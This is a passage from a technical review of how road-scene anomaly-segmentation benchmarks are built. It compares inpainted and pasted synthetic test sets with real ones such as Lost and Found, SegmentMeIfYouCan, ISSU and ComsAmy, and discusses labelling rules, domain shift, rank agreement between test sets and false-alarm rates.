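Good training images are not necessarily good test images, since even crudely pasted objects improve detectors. The ClimaOoD results in the last column call for caution because the original RbA has the lowest AP of the four there, nearly 30 points behind UNO, but the highest on three of the real test sets. The generated streets may be difficult for RbA in a way that real streets are not.

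Averaged over the six places, FPR95 was only 0.6 to 1.7 points higher in adverse conditions than in clear ones. The place mattered more. RbA's FPR95 in clear conditions ranged from 20% on highways to 35% in tunnels. Either these detectors work well in bad weather, or the generated weather is milder than actual bad weather.

### Faults that remain

Painted objects tend to fill the box they are given. According to the POC paper, Stable Diffusion adjusts the size somewhat, painting a bird much smaller than a garbage bin in the same box, but the box still largely determines the size. If the box is too small for a whole animal, the model may paint only the head. Very small objects are also hard to paint. For *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) had to enlarge the area around such objects before painting and shrink it afterwards.

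The model's output may also fail to match the text. The model may paint nothing on an empty stretch of road, which is easy to notice. The unwanted cars in the training images of Ilyas and colleagues were harder to catch, because checking only whether an object is present does not reveal them. They instead used a detector to classify the object as one of two names, such as "penguin" or "car". After they removed these cars, they had 11% fewer anomalies than attempts.

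A separate model draws the mask of a painted object and may mistakenly include some road or leave out a leg, whereas the mask of a pasted or rendered object is exact. Loiseau and colleagues take the mask from the square before the final refinement, which can still change the object's edge.

Small labelling errors can have a large effect on FPR95. Suppose 6% of the pixels marked as anomalous are really road. A perfect detector gives high scores to the other 94%, but to reach 95% recall it must also flag a sixth of the mislabelled road pixels. If those score like other normal pixels, the threshold that catches a sixth of them also flags about a sixth of the normal pixels in the image, so the detector's FPR95 is about 17% instead of zero.

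Automatic rejection favours objects that another model can recognize. Yang and colleagues had people check 1,000 inpainted images and ran Grounding DINO, the part of Grounded Segment Anything that locates objects, on the same images. Its detections of the requested object were correct 96% of the time, but it found only 39% of the objects that people considered successfully painted. POC may do better because it searches only the painted region. Even so, its test sets probably contain too few odd-looking or indistinct objects, which are the ones a detector for unknown objects most needs to be tested on.

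The objects are also limited to those that someone thinks to name and the generator can draw. POC's list includes "garbage dumped on the street", but much real debris has no obvious name. Better generators may not remove these limits. Yang and colleagues found that the newer models Flux and Qwen Image make more convincing pictures of objects in their usual surroundings, but are worse than Stable Diffusion at painting objects where they do not belong.

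## How test sets of real images are built

Photographs of real anomalies have no traces of insertion, but they are hard to find. Researchers obtain them by placing objects on the road, searching the web, treating familiar objects as unknown, or looking through recordings of ordinary traffic. They then label the pixels by hand, so they must decide exactly what counts as an anomaly.

The main test sets differ widely. The shares below are of the whole image area, including void.

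| Test set | Origin of the anomalies | Images | Object types | Anomalous share | Place | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test part | Placed on the road | 1,203 | 9 or 35 | 0.12% | Germany | Clear |
| FS Lost & Found, public part | Placed on the road | 100 | 7 | 0.23% | Germany | Clear |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | 100 | 26 | 13.8% | Worldwide | Clear, snow |
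| RoadObstacle21 | Placed on the road | 327 | 31 | 0.12% | Germany, Switzerland | Mostly clear, with 85 extra images at night or in bad weather |
| BDD-Anomaly | Familiar classes held out | 810 | 3 | 0.83% | United States | Clear, rain, snow, night |
| ISSU, single images | Found in traffic | 980 | Not counted | 2.2% | India | Day, low light, rain, fog |
| ISSU, video | Found in traffic | 1,140 | Not counted | 1.2% | India | Day, low light, rain |
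| ComsAmy | Web photographs | 468 | 48 | 13.0% | Seven kinds of landscape | Clear and six adverse conditions |

### Objects placed on the road

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) wanted to detect cargo that had fallen onto the road. They cite a 2004 figure of 25,000 crashes a year in the United States due to road debris. They placed objects such as a wooden pallet and a soccer ball on streets around Stuttgart and filmed them from a moving car with two cameras mounted 21 cm apart. The setup was the same as for Cityscapes, so the pictures are similar to those used to train networks on that dataset.

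The recordings consist of 112 sequences from 13 places. Pinggera and colleagues labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, outlining the obstacles precisely and the road only coarsely. They ignored objects less than 5 cm high, which they considered harmless. The training and test parts come from different places, and nine of the 35 test objects do not appear in the training part.

Sources disagree on how many object types the dataset contains. Pinggera and colleagues count 37 in the whole set, and Bogdoll and colleagues count 42. Chan and colleagues list only nine in the test part, and seven after removing children and bicycles, so they probably grouped similar objects. Their comparison with the 31 types in their own obstacle set may therefore exaggerate the difference in variety.

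The test images are also less varied than one would expect from their number. Chan and colleagues show a sequence that contributes 18 test frames, several of them nearly identical. A detector that misses the object in one of these frames will probably miss it in the others.

The best-known error in Lost and Found is that it labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes has classes for both. The labels were right for their original purpose, because Pinggera and colleagues' detector has no object classes. It uses the two camera views to test whether each patch of the image fits a flat road or an upright surface, so it treats a child like any other obstacle. The labels became wrong when other researchers used them to test for unfamiliar objects, because a network that correctly recognizes a child as a person then loses points. Chan and colleagues removed the affected images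 and some others with invalid labels, which reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043.

Blum and colleagues had already made a similar correction for FS Lost & Found. They removed the sequences with children or bicycles, kept at least every sixth image of the rest, and dropped images without any object. They also labelled the surroundings, marking the Cityscapes classes as normal and everything else as void. They considered the original test too easy because objects clearly differ in texture from the road, whereas a building may be harder to tell from an anomaly. The resulting dataset has 100 public and 275 hidden images from separate places.

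The original download site for Lost and Found has since gone offline, according to an unofficial copy, Hugging Face's *LostAndFoundDataset*.

### Photographs from the web

RoadAnomaly21 is the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC). It extends Road Anomaly, the earlier set of 60 web photographs. Chan and colleagues removed poor pictures and those without a clear road scene, corrected labels, and added 68 new photographs, for a total of 100. All the pictures have open licences, so the researchers can share them.

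Each photograph shows a different scene. Animals are the only anomalies in 59 of them and vehicles in 23. Another seven show both, and the remaining 11 show other things, such as tents or traffic cones. The 262 anomalous regions range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, and the largest covers more than a third of an image. People tend to photograph and upload a street scene because something unusual is prominent in it, which may be why anomalies take up so much of these pictures.

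Web photographs come from many countries and show animals and vehicles that researchers could hardly place on a public road. But researchers cannot control the camera, the distance to the object or the surroundings. When a detector fails on a picture of an elephant on a dirt road, either the elephant or the dirt road may have caused the failure.

### The same kind of obstacle on different roads

For RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track of SMIYC, Chan and colleagues placed objects on the road. They took 222 new photographs and added 105 from earlier work. The objects include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. They appear at various distances, which differ noticeably between images of the same scene.

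The road surfaces vary much more than in Lost and Found, and Chan and colleagues report results for each surface separately. In the table, Maximized Entropy is a detector trained to spread its class probabilities evenly on pictures of unfamiliar objects. Road Inpainting repaints patches of the road and looks for differences between the repainted image and the photograph. F1 is the component-wise score.

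| Road | Images | AP, Maximized Entropy | F1, Maximized Entropy | AP, Road Inpainting | F1, Road Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 33 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 74.7 |
| Dark asphalt after rain | 47 | 96.9 | 71.9 | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 94.8 | 70.2 | 93.5 | 79.8 |
| Bricks | 39 | 93.9 | 61.0 | 93.5 | 73.7 |
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 40 | 77.1 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 18.4 |
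| Motorway | 30 | 64.3 | 35.1 | 83.1 | 78.1 |
| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 72 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 29.4 | 22.0 |

Reflections and cracks make both detectors less accurate. The differences in AP could partly reflect how much of each subset the obstacles cover, but F1 varies just as widely. Maximized Entropy has a much higher AP than Road Inpainting on the full set (85.1 to 52.6), but Road Inpainting does clearly better on the motorway. Road Inpainting also has the higher AP on the extra images taken at night and in snowstorms, which Chan and colleagues leave out of the main score because those images look so different from the others. With 30 to 72 images per surface, the exact figures are uncertain, but a test set filmed on only one kind of road could clearly give a misleading result.

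### Anomaly, normal or void

The two SMIYC tracks use different labelling rules. In RoadAnomaly21, anything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes is normal. An object that does not clearly fit any of them is an anomaly, wherever it appears. Annotators mark things such as mountains or street lights as void if they fit no class but are of little interest as anomalies. They also mark a region as void when it is hard to classify because the whole scene looks so unlike Cityscapes.

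In RoadObstacle21, the question is only whether a car could drive there. Annotators label the drivable surface as normal, including patches that look different from the rest of the road. Any object surrounded by that surface is an obstacle, and everything beyond the road is void. Applied to some typical cases, the rules give these labels:

| Part of the picture | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
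| Cow standing on the road | Anomaly | Obstacle |
| Cow in a field beside the road | Anomaly | Void |
| Car ahead, surrounded by road | Normal | Obstacle |
| Repaired patch of asphalt | Normal | Normal |
| House | Normal | Void |
| Mountain in the background | Void | Void |

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for adding a track that scores only the road. A driverless car has to know that the road ahead is clear of obstacles of any kind. Scoring only the road also avoids arguments about class boundaries, because a van in the lane is an obstacle whether or not it counts as a "car". In practice, they chose only obstacles that are also anomalies, meaning objects outside the Cityscapes classes, so detectors designed to find either obstacles or anomalies can take part.

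At least three people reviewed each labelled image. Chan and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed, so the reliability of the labels on difficult objects is unknown.

Chan and colleagues also keep the test labels private. Entrants download the photographs, run their detector and submit its output to a server. Only 10 labelled images from the anomaly track and 30 from the obstacle track are public, whereas all the labels for Lost and Found and BDD-Anomaly are public. Private labels make it harder to tune a detector to the test objects, but not impossible, since anyone could label the 100 photographs of RoadAnomaly21 by hand. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may still design methods that fit their benchmark too closely.

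### The rickshaw

Cityscapes has no class for motorized rickshaws, which have three wheels and a cabin like a small car's. Chan and colleagues count them as anomalies in RoadAnomaly21, along with jet skis and horse-drawn carriages, although the boundary between rickshaws and cars is unclear. A detector that mistakes a rickshaw for a car therefore misses an anomaly.

The Indian dataset ISSU treats rickshaws as void because they are common on Indian roads, so a detector may call one a car, a motorcycle or an anomaly without affecting its score. Both datasets' choices are reasonable. RoadAnomaly21 follows the Cityscapes class list, while ISSU also considers how common an object is where the car drives. But a detector that handles rickshaws badly will look worse on RoadAnomaly21 than on ISSU for this reason alone.

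Unfamiliar vehicles seem to be difficult to detect in general. Maximized Entropy has an F1 of 41.9 on images that contain only animals and 16.2 on images that contain only vehicles. A tractor has wheels, windows and headlights like a truck, which is one of the 19 classes, while a cow resembles none of them.

### Familiar classes treated as unknown

Hendrycks and colleagues built BDD-Anomaly from an existing dataset, so they didn't have to stage scenes or search for images. They started with BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images with labels for every pixel, and chose three of its classes as anomalies: motorcycles, bicycles and trains. They moved every image containing one of these from the training and validation sets to a new test set of 810 images. The remaining training images contain no labelled examples of the three classes, so these classes are new to a network trained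 on those images.

This takes almost no additional labelling, and the objects are in natural positions, in real traffic and in all kinds of weather. Several of the problems come from the choice of classes:

- The test covers only three kinds of object, all of them ordinary, so it shows little about how a detector would respond to a mattress or a deer.
- Some resemble classes that remain in training. A train looks like a bus, for example.
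- Moving the images with bicycles and motorcycles probably also removes most riders from training, although only their vehicles count as anomalies.
- The test works only for networks trained on the reduced dataset. Cityscapes has classes for all three objects, so a network trained on Cityscapes already knows them.

For this last reason, Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on BDD-Anomaly. They also found ordinary objects mislabelled as trains or bicycles. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a later set, Vistas-NP, that avoids the resemblance between trains and buses by holding out all human classes instead. It has 11,167 test images from several countries, but its "anomalies" are people, whom any real driving system would be trained to recognize.

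### Anomalies found in Indian traffic

Ordinary recordings also contain unusual objects, and software can narrow the search for them. For CODA-ONCE, a test set that Bogdoll and colleagues describe, a program flagged clusters of lidar points that an object detector could not identify in the camera image. People then checked the suggestions and added objects by hand. Relying on software in this way could favour objects that stand out in lidar data.

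Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues built the ISSU dataset using human annotators and existing recordings from India, where unusual objects are common on the roads. They presented it in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* at the 2025 CVPR conference. The roads are crowded and often have no clear edge. Anomalies include tyres, water tanks, piles of sand, animals, fruit sellers' goods and deep potholes.

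The annotators searched for objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, were on the road or within about 2 metres of it, and were likely to damage a vehicle or make it swerve. Images with such objects became the test set, and the rest became the training set. Unfamiliar objects farther away were labelled void, as were common ones such as rickshaws and banners. The seven annotators trained until they reached 95% accuracy on the Cityscapes labels, then worked for two months.

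ISSU has three parts. The training part has 3,436 images without anomalies, plus 762 for validation. The first test part has 980 single images recorded in the same way as the training images. The second test part has 1,140 labelled frames from 103 short clips, filmed with a lower-quality consumer dashcam.

Researchers usually train on Cityscapes and test on whatever anomaly images are available, so a poor score may be due to the objects or to the unfamiliar surroundings. Unlike the other real test sets, ISSU lets them train the same detector once on Indian streets and once on Cityscapes, and test both versions on the same images.

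### The effect of place and camera

Laskar and colleagues ran these tests on leading detectors. The table shows results for three of them, scored over the whole image except void regions. Unlike PixOOD, the versions of RbA and UNO shown here were also trained on example anomalies.

| Trained on | Tested on | AP, RbA | FPR95, RbA | AP, UNO | FPR95, UNO | AP, PixOOD | FPR95, PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
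| India | Single images | 79.1 | 3.9 | 71.4 | 3.0 | 20.3 | 39.4 |
| Cityscapes | Single images | 56.4 | 80.7 | 55.5 | 92.9 | 11.4 | 73.7 |
| India | Dashcam | 37.7 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 56.5 |
| Cityscapes | Dashcam | 24.6 | 91.6 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 4.8 | 80.7 |

On the single images, UNO's false positive rate is 3% after training on images from India and 93% after training on Cityscapes. The anomalies are the same in both cases, so unfamiliar objects alone cannot explain the 93%. The 3% may be somewhat too low, because Laskar and colleagues split the images by whether they contain anomalies rather than by place, so images from the same street may be in both the training and test sets.

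UNO's rate of 93%, like LR's 100% on Lost and Found, is mostly due to a minority of missed objects. The version of UNO trained on Cityscapes still catches 79% of anomalous pixels when it may wrongly flag only 5% of normal ones. The pixels it misses include entire objects.

Because ISSU also labels the 19 ordinary classes, Laskar and colleagues could measure how a threshold set for 95% recall affects the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class. The threshold lowers this overlap from 72.9 to 67.8 for RbA trained on images from India, and from 57.5 to 11.9 for RbA trained on Cityscapes, because the areas the latter flags as anomalies cover most of the street.

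Even detectors trained on Indian images score lower on the dashcam frames than on the single images. This drop can't be attributed to the camera alone, because the dashcam frames show different scenes and about a quarter of them were taken in low light, compared with 13% of the single images. Low light doesn't fully explain the drop either, since in daylight alone RbA's AP still falls from 79.6 to 40.8 and its false positive rate rises from 3.4% to 23.0%. Laskar and colleagues conclude that training on local images improves results by a significant margin, but UNO's AP on the dashcam frames is higher after training on Cityscapes.

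The results look very different when only the road and the anomalies count:

| Trained on | Tested on | AP, RbA | FPR95, RbA | AP, UNO | FPR95, UNO | AP, PixOOD | FPR95, PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Single images | 95.8 | 1.7 | 94.0 | 1.2 | 93.1 | 4.3 |
| Cityscapes | Single images | 76.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 90.8 | 92.3 | 5.1 |
| India | Dashcam | 57.2 | 33.7 | 56.1 | 92.3 | 83.1 | 10.1 |
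| Cityscapes | Dashcam | 37.9 | 87.9 | 49.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 10.8 |

PixOOD has by far the lowest AP on the whole image, but on the road it is the best of the three in every row except the first. It raises many false alarms on shops, signs and crowds, which the road-only score excludes. The training location barely affects its score on the road, probably because asphalt looks similar in Germany and India. RbA and UNO still have high false positive rates, since restricting the score to the road does not help them find objects they miss.

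### Bad weather

Xia and colleagues collected the photographs for ComsAmy from the internet, 250 in clear weather and 218 at night or in rain, fog, frost, blizzards or sandstorms. Their labelling rule resembles ISSU's. An anomaly must lie outside the 19 classes, be on the driving area or able to move onto it, and be large or heavy enough to affect the car in a collision. A roadside billboard or a small twig is labelled void.

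The detector RPL has an AP of 65.4 on the clear images and 49.7 on those taken in other conditions, and its false positive rate rises from 43.6% to 61.4%. Rain, blizzards and sandstorms reduce detection performance the most, while night, frost and fog have less effect. But the photographs for each condition show different animals in different landscapes. A sandstorm picture probably also shows a desert road, which is unlike anything in Cityscapes, so the drop is not due to the weather alone.

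ISSU also has 132 low-light images, a group that includes rain and fog, from the same country as its daylight images. RbA's AP is only slightly lower on them than on the daylight images (75.4 instead of 79.6), but its false positive rate rises from 3.4% to 74.4%. With so few images, a few missed objects could account for much of that increase.

### Separating the objects

The 262 anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 are connected regions, which can contain several objects. If the sheep in a flock overlap in the picture, the whole flock counts as one region. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) outlined every object separately and found 739 in the same 100 photographs. For RoadObstacle21 the count rose from 388 to 557, partly because they also included the 85 night and bad-weather images.

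They also relabelled FS Lost & Found and tested three detectors that outline individual objects. Their AP counts objects instead of pixels, so its values are not comparable with the pixel AP above. The best detector, UGainS, scored 27.1 on FS Lost & Found, 27.2 on RoadObstacle21 and only 11.4 on RoadAnomaly21, where some flocks contain dozens of sheep. Across the three sets, it scored 34.4 on objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels and 8.5 on smaller ones. UGainS builds on RbA, which gets very high pixel scores on the same kind of image, so a high pixel score does not mean that a detector can separate objects or find small ones.

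## Where real test images mislead

A detector can find the anomalies in real photographs and still get a low score. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* argues that the whole background of photographs from the web differs from that of the training images, so a detector may lose points for flagging an unfamiliar road, wall or sky. The score would then underestimate how well the detector finds anomalies on streets like those it trained on.

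Other researchers also see a large difference in background. *RbA* (2022), which introduced the detector of that name, says both SMIYC tracks look very different from Cityscapes. Shoeb and colleagues exclude Road Anomaly from their comparison because its pictures differ from Cityscapes in viewpoint and camera height, which can produce scenes that a driverless car would rarely see.

### The same kinds of object in three settings

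POC's three test sets place the same 25 kinds of anomaly against different backgrounds, which helps separate the effect of the street from that of the object. The table shows results for three detectors, all trained on Cityscapes and fine-tuned on pasted COCO objects.

| Detector | AP, Cityscapes | AP, India | AP, night and bad weather | FPR95, Cityscapes | FPR95, India | FPR95, night and bad weather |
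|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.9 | 85.5 | 72.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| RbA | 92.9 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| RPL | 88.4 | 78.7 | 65.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The kinds of object cannot explain these drops. A different share of anomalous pixels could affect AP, but it would not explain why FPR95 also gets worse. The ranking of the methods changes too, with RbA 4.5 points ahead of RPL on Cityscapes but 33 points behind it at night and in bad weather.

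How much AP a detector loses also depends on its training data. When RPL was trained on inpainted objects of the same 25 kinds, its AP fell by only 7.5 points from Cityscapes to the bad-weather set, compared with the 23 points in the table, where it was trained on pasted COCO objects. Mask2Anomaly lost about 21 points with either kind of training.

The POC paper attributes the drops to false alarms, because anomalous pixels scored very high in every set while normal pixels scored higher in unfamiliar scenes. In one example, Mask2Anomaly gave a high anomaly score to the night sky. In another, it highlighted an unusual car on an Indian street, although "car" is one of its training classes.

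The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the background. The three sets contain the same kinds of objects, but the generator created new ones for each photograph and matched them to its lighting. A dark garbage bag is harder to see on an unlit street than in daylight, so some of the drop at night may come from the objects rather than the background.

### Smog, blur and a partial correction

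In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) added random smog, colour shifts and blur to the 30 public images of FS Static, changing the look of the whole image but keeping the same objects. The AP of PEBAL, a detector trained on pasted objects, fell from 92.1 to 57.0, and its FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 97.2%. All six detectors they tested had an FPR95 of about 90% or more on the altered images.

Gao and colleagues explain that detectors mistake a change in the scene for a new object and give familiar classes high anomaly scores. The smog and blur probably also hid parts of some objects, since an FPR95 of 97% means that the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous pixels rank below nearly all normal pixels.

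Their remedy provides evidence about real photographs. Many segmentation networks rescale their internal features using averages and variances from the training images, and these values no longer fit when the scene looks different. ATTA compares the features of each new image with the training statistics and estimates the probability P that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain. It then uses a mixture of the two averages:

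μ = P · μ(image) + (1 − P) · μ(training)

It mixes the variances in the same way. This step adjusts only for the overall look of the image and uses no examples of anomalies. On the real photographs of Road Anomaly, it raised PEBAL's AP from 45.1 to 55.8 and lowered its FPR95 from 44.6% to 37.5%. Unfamiliar scenery therefore accounted for some of PEBAL's poor result, but most of the false alarms remained after the correction.

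A second step retrains the last part of the network on each test image, using the network's own confident predictions as labels. With both steps, PEBAL gained 14 points of AP on Road Anomaly but only 7 on FS Lost & Found, whose streets look much more like Cityscapes.

### Whether a test should include unfamiliar streets

Gao, Yan and He reply to the background argument by saying that domain shift is common in real situations. A car that raises constant false alarms in fog has a problem that a test without fog would not reveal. The POC paper answers that operators will deploy such systems carefully in restricted areas, such as one city, so a test of the risk from anomalies should ideally have no domain shift.

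The answer works better for place than for weather, because an operator can keep a car out of unfamiliar cities, but every city has night and rain. In POC's own results, the three detectors lost 8 to 10 points of AP when moved to Indian streets and 21 to 61 points when moved to night and bad weather. An operator could train the network on local images taken in all these conditions, and the right test images would then show the same conditions. That supports matching the test to the intended use, but Cityscapes shows neither night nor heavy rain.

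The Indian photographs of Laskar and colleagues, which contain real anomalies, support the background argument in one respect. UNO's false positive rate on them was far higher after training on Cityscapes than after training on Indian streets. But the version trained on Cityscapes also gave some entire objects low anomaly scores, whereas POC's anomalies kept their high scores. This contradicts part of the argument, since the unfamiliar streets seem to have caused missed objects as well as false alarms.

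Better training can also reduce the effect of unfamiliar backgrounds. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network on generated images that combine new objects with changes to the whole scene. It reached an AP of 90.4 on POC's bad-weather set, against 73.8 for Mask2Anomaly. On the SMIYC anomaly track, where unfamiliar backgrounds are supposed to lower scores, the detector in *LARAD* (2026) has an AP of 96.6 and an FPR95 of 2.5%. An unfamiliar background may therefore explain a particular detector's poor score without preventing other detectors from scoring well.

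### Real test sets disagree with each other

If real images were a reliable standard, two real test sets should rank detectors in roughly the same order. Chan and colleagues scored ten methods on both RoadAnomaly21 and the 100 public images of FS Lost & Found:

| Method | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | Rank | AP, FS Lost & Found | Rank | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, FS Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
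| Maximized Entropy | 85.5 | 1 | 44.3 | 2 | 15.0 | 37.7 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 2 | 64.9 | 1 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 3 | 5.1 | 9 | 25.9 | 29.8 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 4 | 8.9 | 7 | 70.8 | 42.2 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 5 | 11.7 | 6 | 63.5 | 15.3 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 6 | 15.5 | 4 | 71.7 | 38.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 7 | 14.4 | 5 | 69.5 | 47.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0 | 8 | 5.6 | 8 | 72.0 | 40.5 |
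| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 9 | 32.9 | 3 | 87.0 | 8.7 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 91.1 | 90.4 |

Chan and colleagues do not report a rank correlation, but it can be calculated from their AP figures. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n the number of methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 92 / (10 · 99) ≈ 0.44

The best two methods and the worst one are the same on both sets, but much of the order in between differs. With FPR95 instead of AP, the correlation is 0.35, so the different shares of anomalous pixels are not the only cause.

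Ten methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.85, and two unrelated rankings of ten methods would agree at least this well about one time in ten. Image resynthesis and Mahalanobis distance contribute 72 of the 92 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without them, the correlation would be 0.76, but there is no good reason to exclude them.

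The results of these two methods differ between datasets for different reasons. Image resynthesis redraws the scene from the network's predicted labels and flags the parts of the original that look different. Its AP falls from 52.3 to 5.1 but its FPR95 hardly changes, so the drop in AP is probably due mostly to the far smaller share of anomalous pixels in FS Lost & Found.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pixel's features lie from their averages in the training data, relative to their usual spread. Its FPR95 falls from 87.0% to 8.7%, which the share of anomalous pixels cannot explain. Chan and colleagues note that domain shift typically degrades methods based on Cityscapes statistics. FS Lost & Found uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so this method clearly illustrates the background effect in real images.

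A method can also perform very differently on two real test sets with similar tasks. Embedding density, the feature-density method from Fishyscapes, has an AP of 61.7 on Lost and Found but 0.8 on RoadObstacle21, although both sets show obstacles on the road and only the road area counts towards the score. Its FPR95 is 10.4% on Lost and Found and 46.4% on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues point to the variety of road surfaces in RoadObstacle21 as an explanation.

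Shoeb and colleagues list sixteen methods on both Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21. The rank correlation between the two sets, calculated from their AP figures, is 0.80, but this mainly reflects the gap between good and poor methods. For the nine methods with the highest AP on Lost and Found, all between 77.9 and 85.1, it is only 0.15. A low correlation is more likely among methods with such similar scores. Still, a developer usually has to choose among good methods, and there is little agreement between the two sets on how those rank. RbA, for example, is seventh on Lost and Found and first on RoadObstacle21.

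### Many frames from few scenes

A test set can contain less evidence than its number of images suggests. Chan and colleagues point out that Lost and Found is large because its images were sampled densely from videos. Their filtered version has 1,043 images but only 12 scenes.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose a set has n images, with m from each scene, and the results on two images from the same scene have a correlation of r. The set then gives about as much information as

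n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent images. No one has published r for these sets, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Test set | Images | Scenes | Equivalent independent images, r = 0.1 | Equivalent independent images, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, filtered | 1,043 | 12 | 109 | 24 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 66 | 16 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.5, Lost and Found would provide less information than RoadAnomaly21 despite having ten times as many images. This calculation is simplified, because it assumes that every scene has the same number of images and treats AP as a plain average over images, which it is not. But a detector's response to a road surface affects every frame filmed on it, so small differences in AP on Lost and Found are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

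### Staged objects on empty roads

Researchers cannot safely put obstacles in front of moving traffic, so they photograph them elsewhere. Laskar and colleagues describe the usual settings as empty roads or parking areas and call many of the scenes "toy-like". They rate the clutter in Lost and Found, FS Lost & Found and RoadObstacle21 as "none". Shoeb and colleagues also attribute overly simple street scenes to safety requirements, and they describe moving anomalies and anomalies partly hidden by other objects as future work.

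Detectors could score higher on staged scenes, such as a box on an empty road, than they would in real traffic. The box has a complete outline against a fairly uniform surface. On a busy street, a car may hide half of the box, and its shadow may fall among many others.

Staging also limits the objects to those people can safely carry and leave on a road. A stuffed toy may stand in for a small animal, but it does not move. ISSU avoids this limit by using objects already in Indian traffic, though its evaluation ignores anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels.

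### False alarms away from the road

Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21 count false alarms only on the road. Image resynthesis has an AP of 57.1 and an FPR95 of 8.8% on Lost and Found. On FS Lost & Found, which takes its images from the same recordings but also scores the labelled surroundings, its AP is only 5.1 and its FPR95 is 29.8%. The void classifier's FPR95 instead falls from 47.0% on Lost and Found to 15.3% on FS Lost & Found. Scoring only the road therefore helps some methods and hurts others, although the two sets also differ in which images they include.

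De Martino and colleagues got the most extreme figures when they scored every pixel in the frame with PixOOD. With the DINOv2 feature network, AP on Lost and Found was only 0.2 and FPR95 was 70.5%. In a typical frame, catching 95% of about 2,500 obstacle pixels would mean flagging roughly 1.5 million of the 2.1 million pixels. The newer DINOv3 was slightly better on the whole frame, with an AP of 0.3 and an FPR95 of 62.1%, although it is worse on the road.

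De Martino and colleagues conclude that the usual score is too optimistic for real use. That is plausible, but an AP of 0.2 probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because Lost and Found doesn't label the surroundings, so even a trash bin on the sidewalk would count as a false alarm. On test sets that do label the surroundings, PixOOD's AP is much higher: 40.6 on FS Lost & Found and, after training on Indian streets, 20.3 on ISSU's single images.

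How much these alarms matter depends on what the car does with them. A planner could ignore a flagged shop sign, but it may need to respond to a deer beside the road, which could be about to cross. Shoeb and colleagues add that a deployed system often gets its road area from another network, whereas the benchmarks use a road area marked by people. If that network mistakes part of the road for sidewalk, the detector may not check that part for obstacles, and the benchmark score does not include this error.

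### No rate of false alarms per kilometre

A car spends nearly all its time on roads without anomalies, but every image in RoadAnomaly21 and FS Lost & Found contains at least one. These sets therefore cannot show how often a detector would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive.

Even a very low FPR95 does not determine how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary driving. The detector in *LARAD* has an FPR95 of 0.07% on RoadObstacle21. In an image with 800,000 road pixels, that is 560 falsely flagged pixels on average. If they form a thin rim around the real obstacle, the detector may raise no alarms on an empty road. If they form a separate blob in every image, a car travelling at 50 km/h and recording ten images per second would get 720 images with a false alarm per kilometre. Only long recordings of ordinary driving could distinguish these cases.

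Chan and colleagues themselves warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". They explain that it applies only to the specified training conditions and that its images are far too few to represent every possible anomaly. Even a detector that found all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 could have a true miss rate of nearly 0.8%, because it would still have a 5% chance of a perfect result:

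(1 − 0.0077)³⁸⁸ ≈ 0.05

The uncertainty is larger than calculated here because the 388 obstacles are not a random, independent sample of those on real roads. Researchers placed them there and photographed them in eight scenes.

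## The same models scored on synthetic and real images

Detectors rank differently on different real test sets, so no synthetic set can match every real ranking. A fairer standard is for a synthetic set to rank detectors about as well as a second real set would. Checking this requires scores for the same trained models on both kinds of image. Fishyscapes has provided such scores since 2019, and later comparisons cover inpainted objects and many more models.

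### Pasted and real objects in Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues tested eleven anomaly scores on the pasted objects of FS Static and the real images of FS Lost & Found. Almost all had a much lower AP on the real images. The flow that takes the minimum over layers had the best AP on pasted objects, 62.1, but only 4.3 on real ones. The exception was Dirichlet DeepLab, which had an AP of 31.3 on pasted objects and 34.3 on real ones.

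Some of the drop comes from the share of anomalous pixels, which is 2.5% in FS Static and 0.3% in FS Lost & Found. Suppose this share changes from p to p′, while the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same at every threshold. A precision of P then becomes

P′ = aP / (aP + 1 − P), where a = [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

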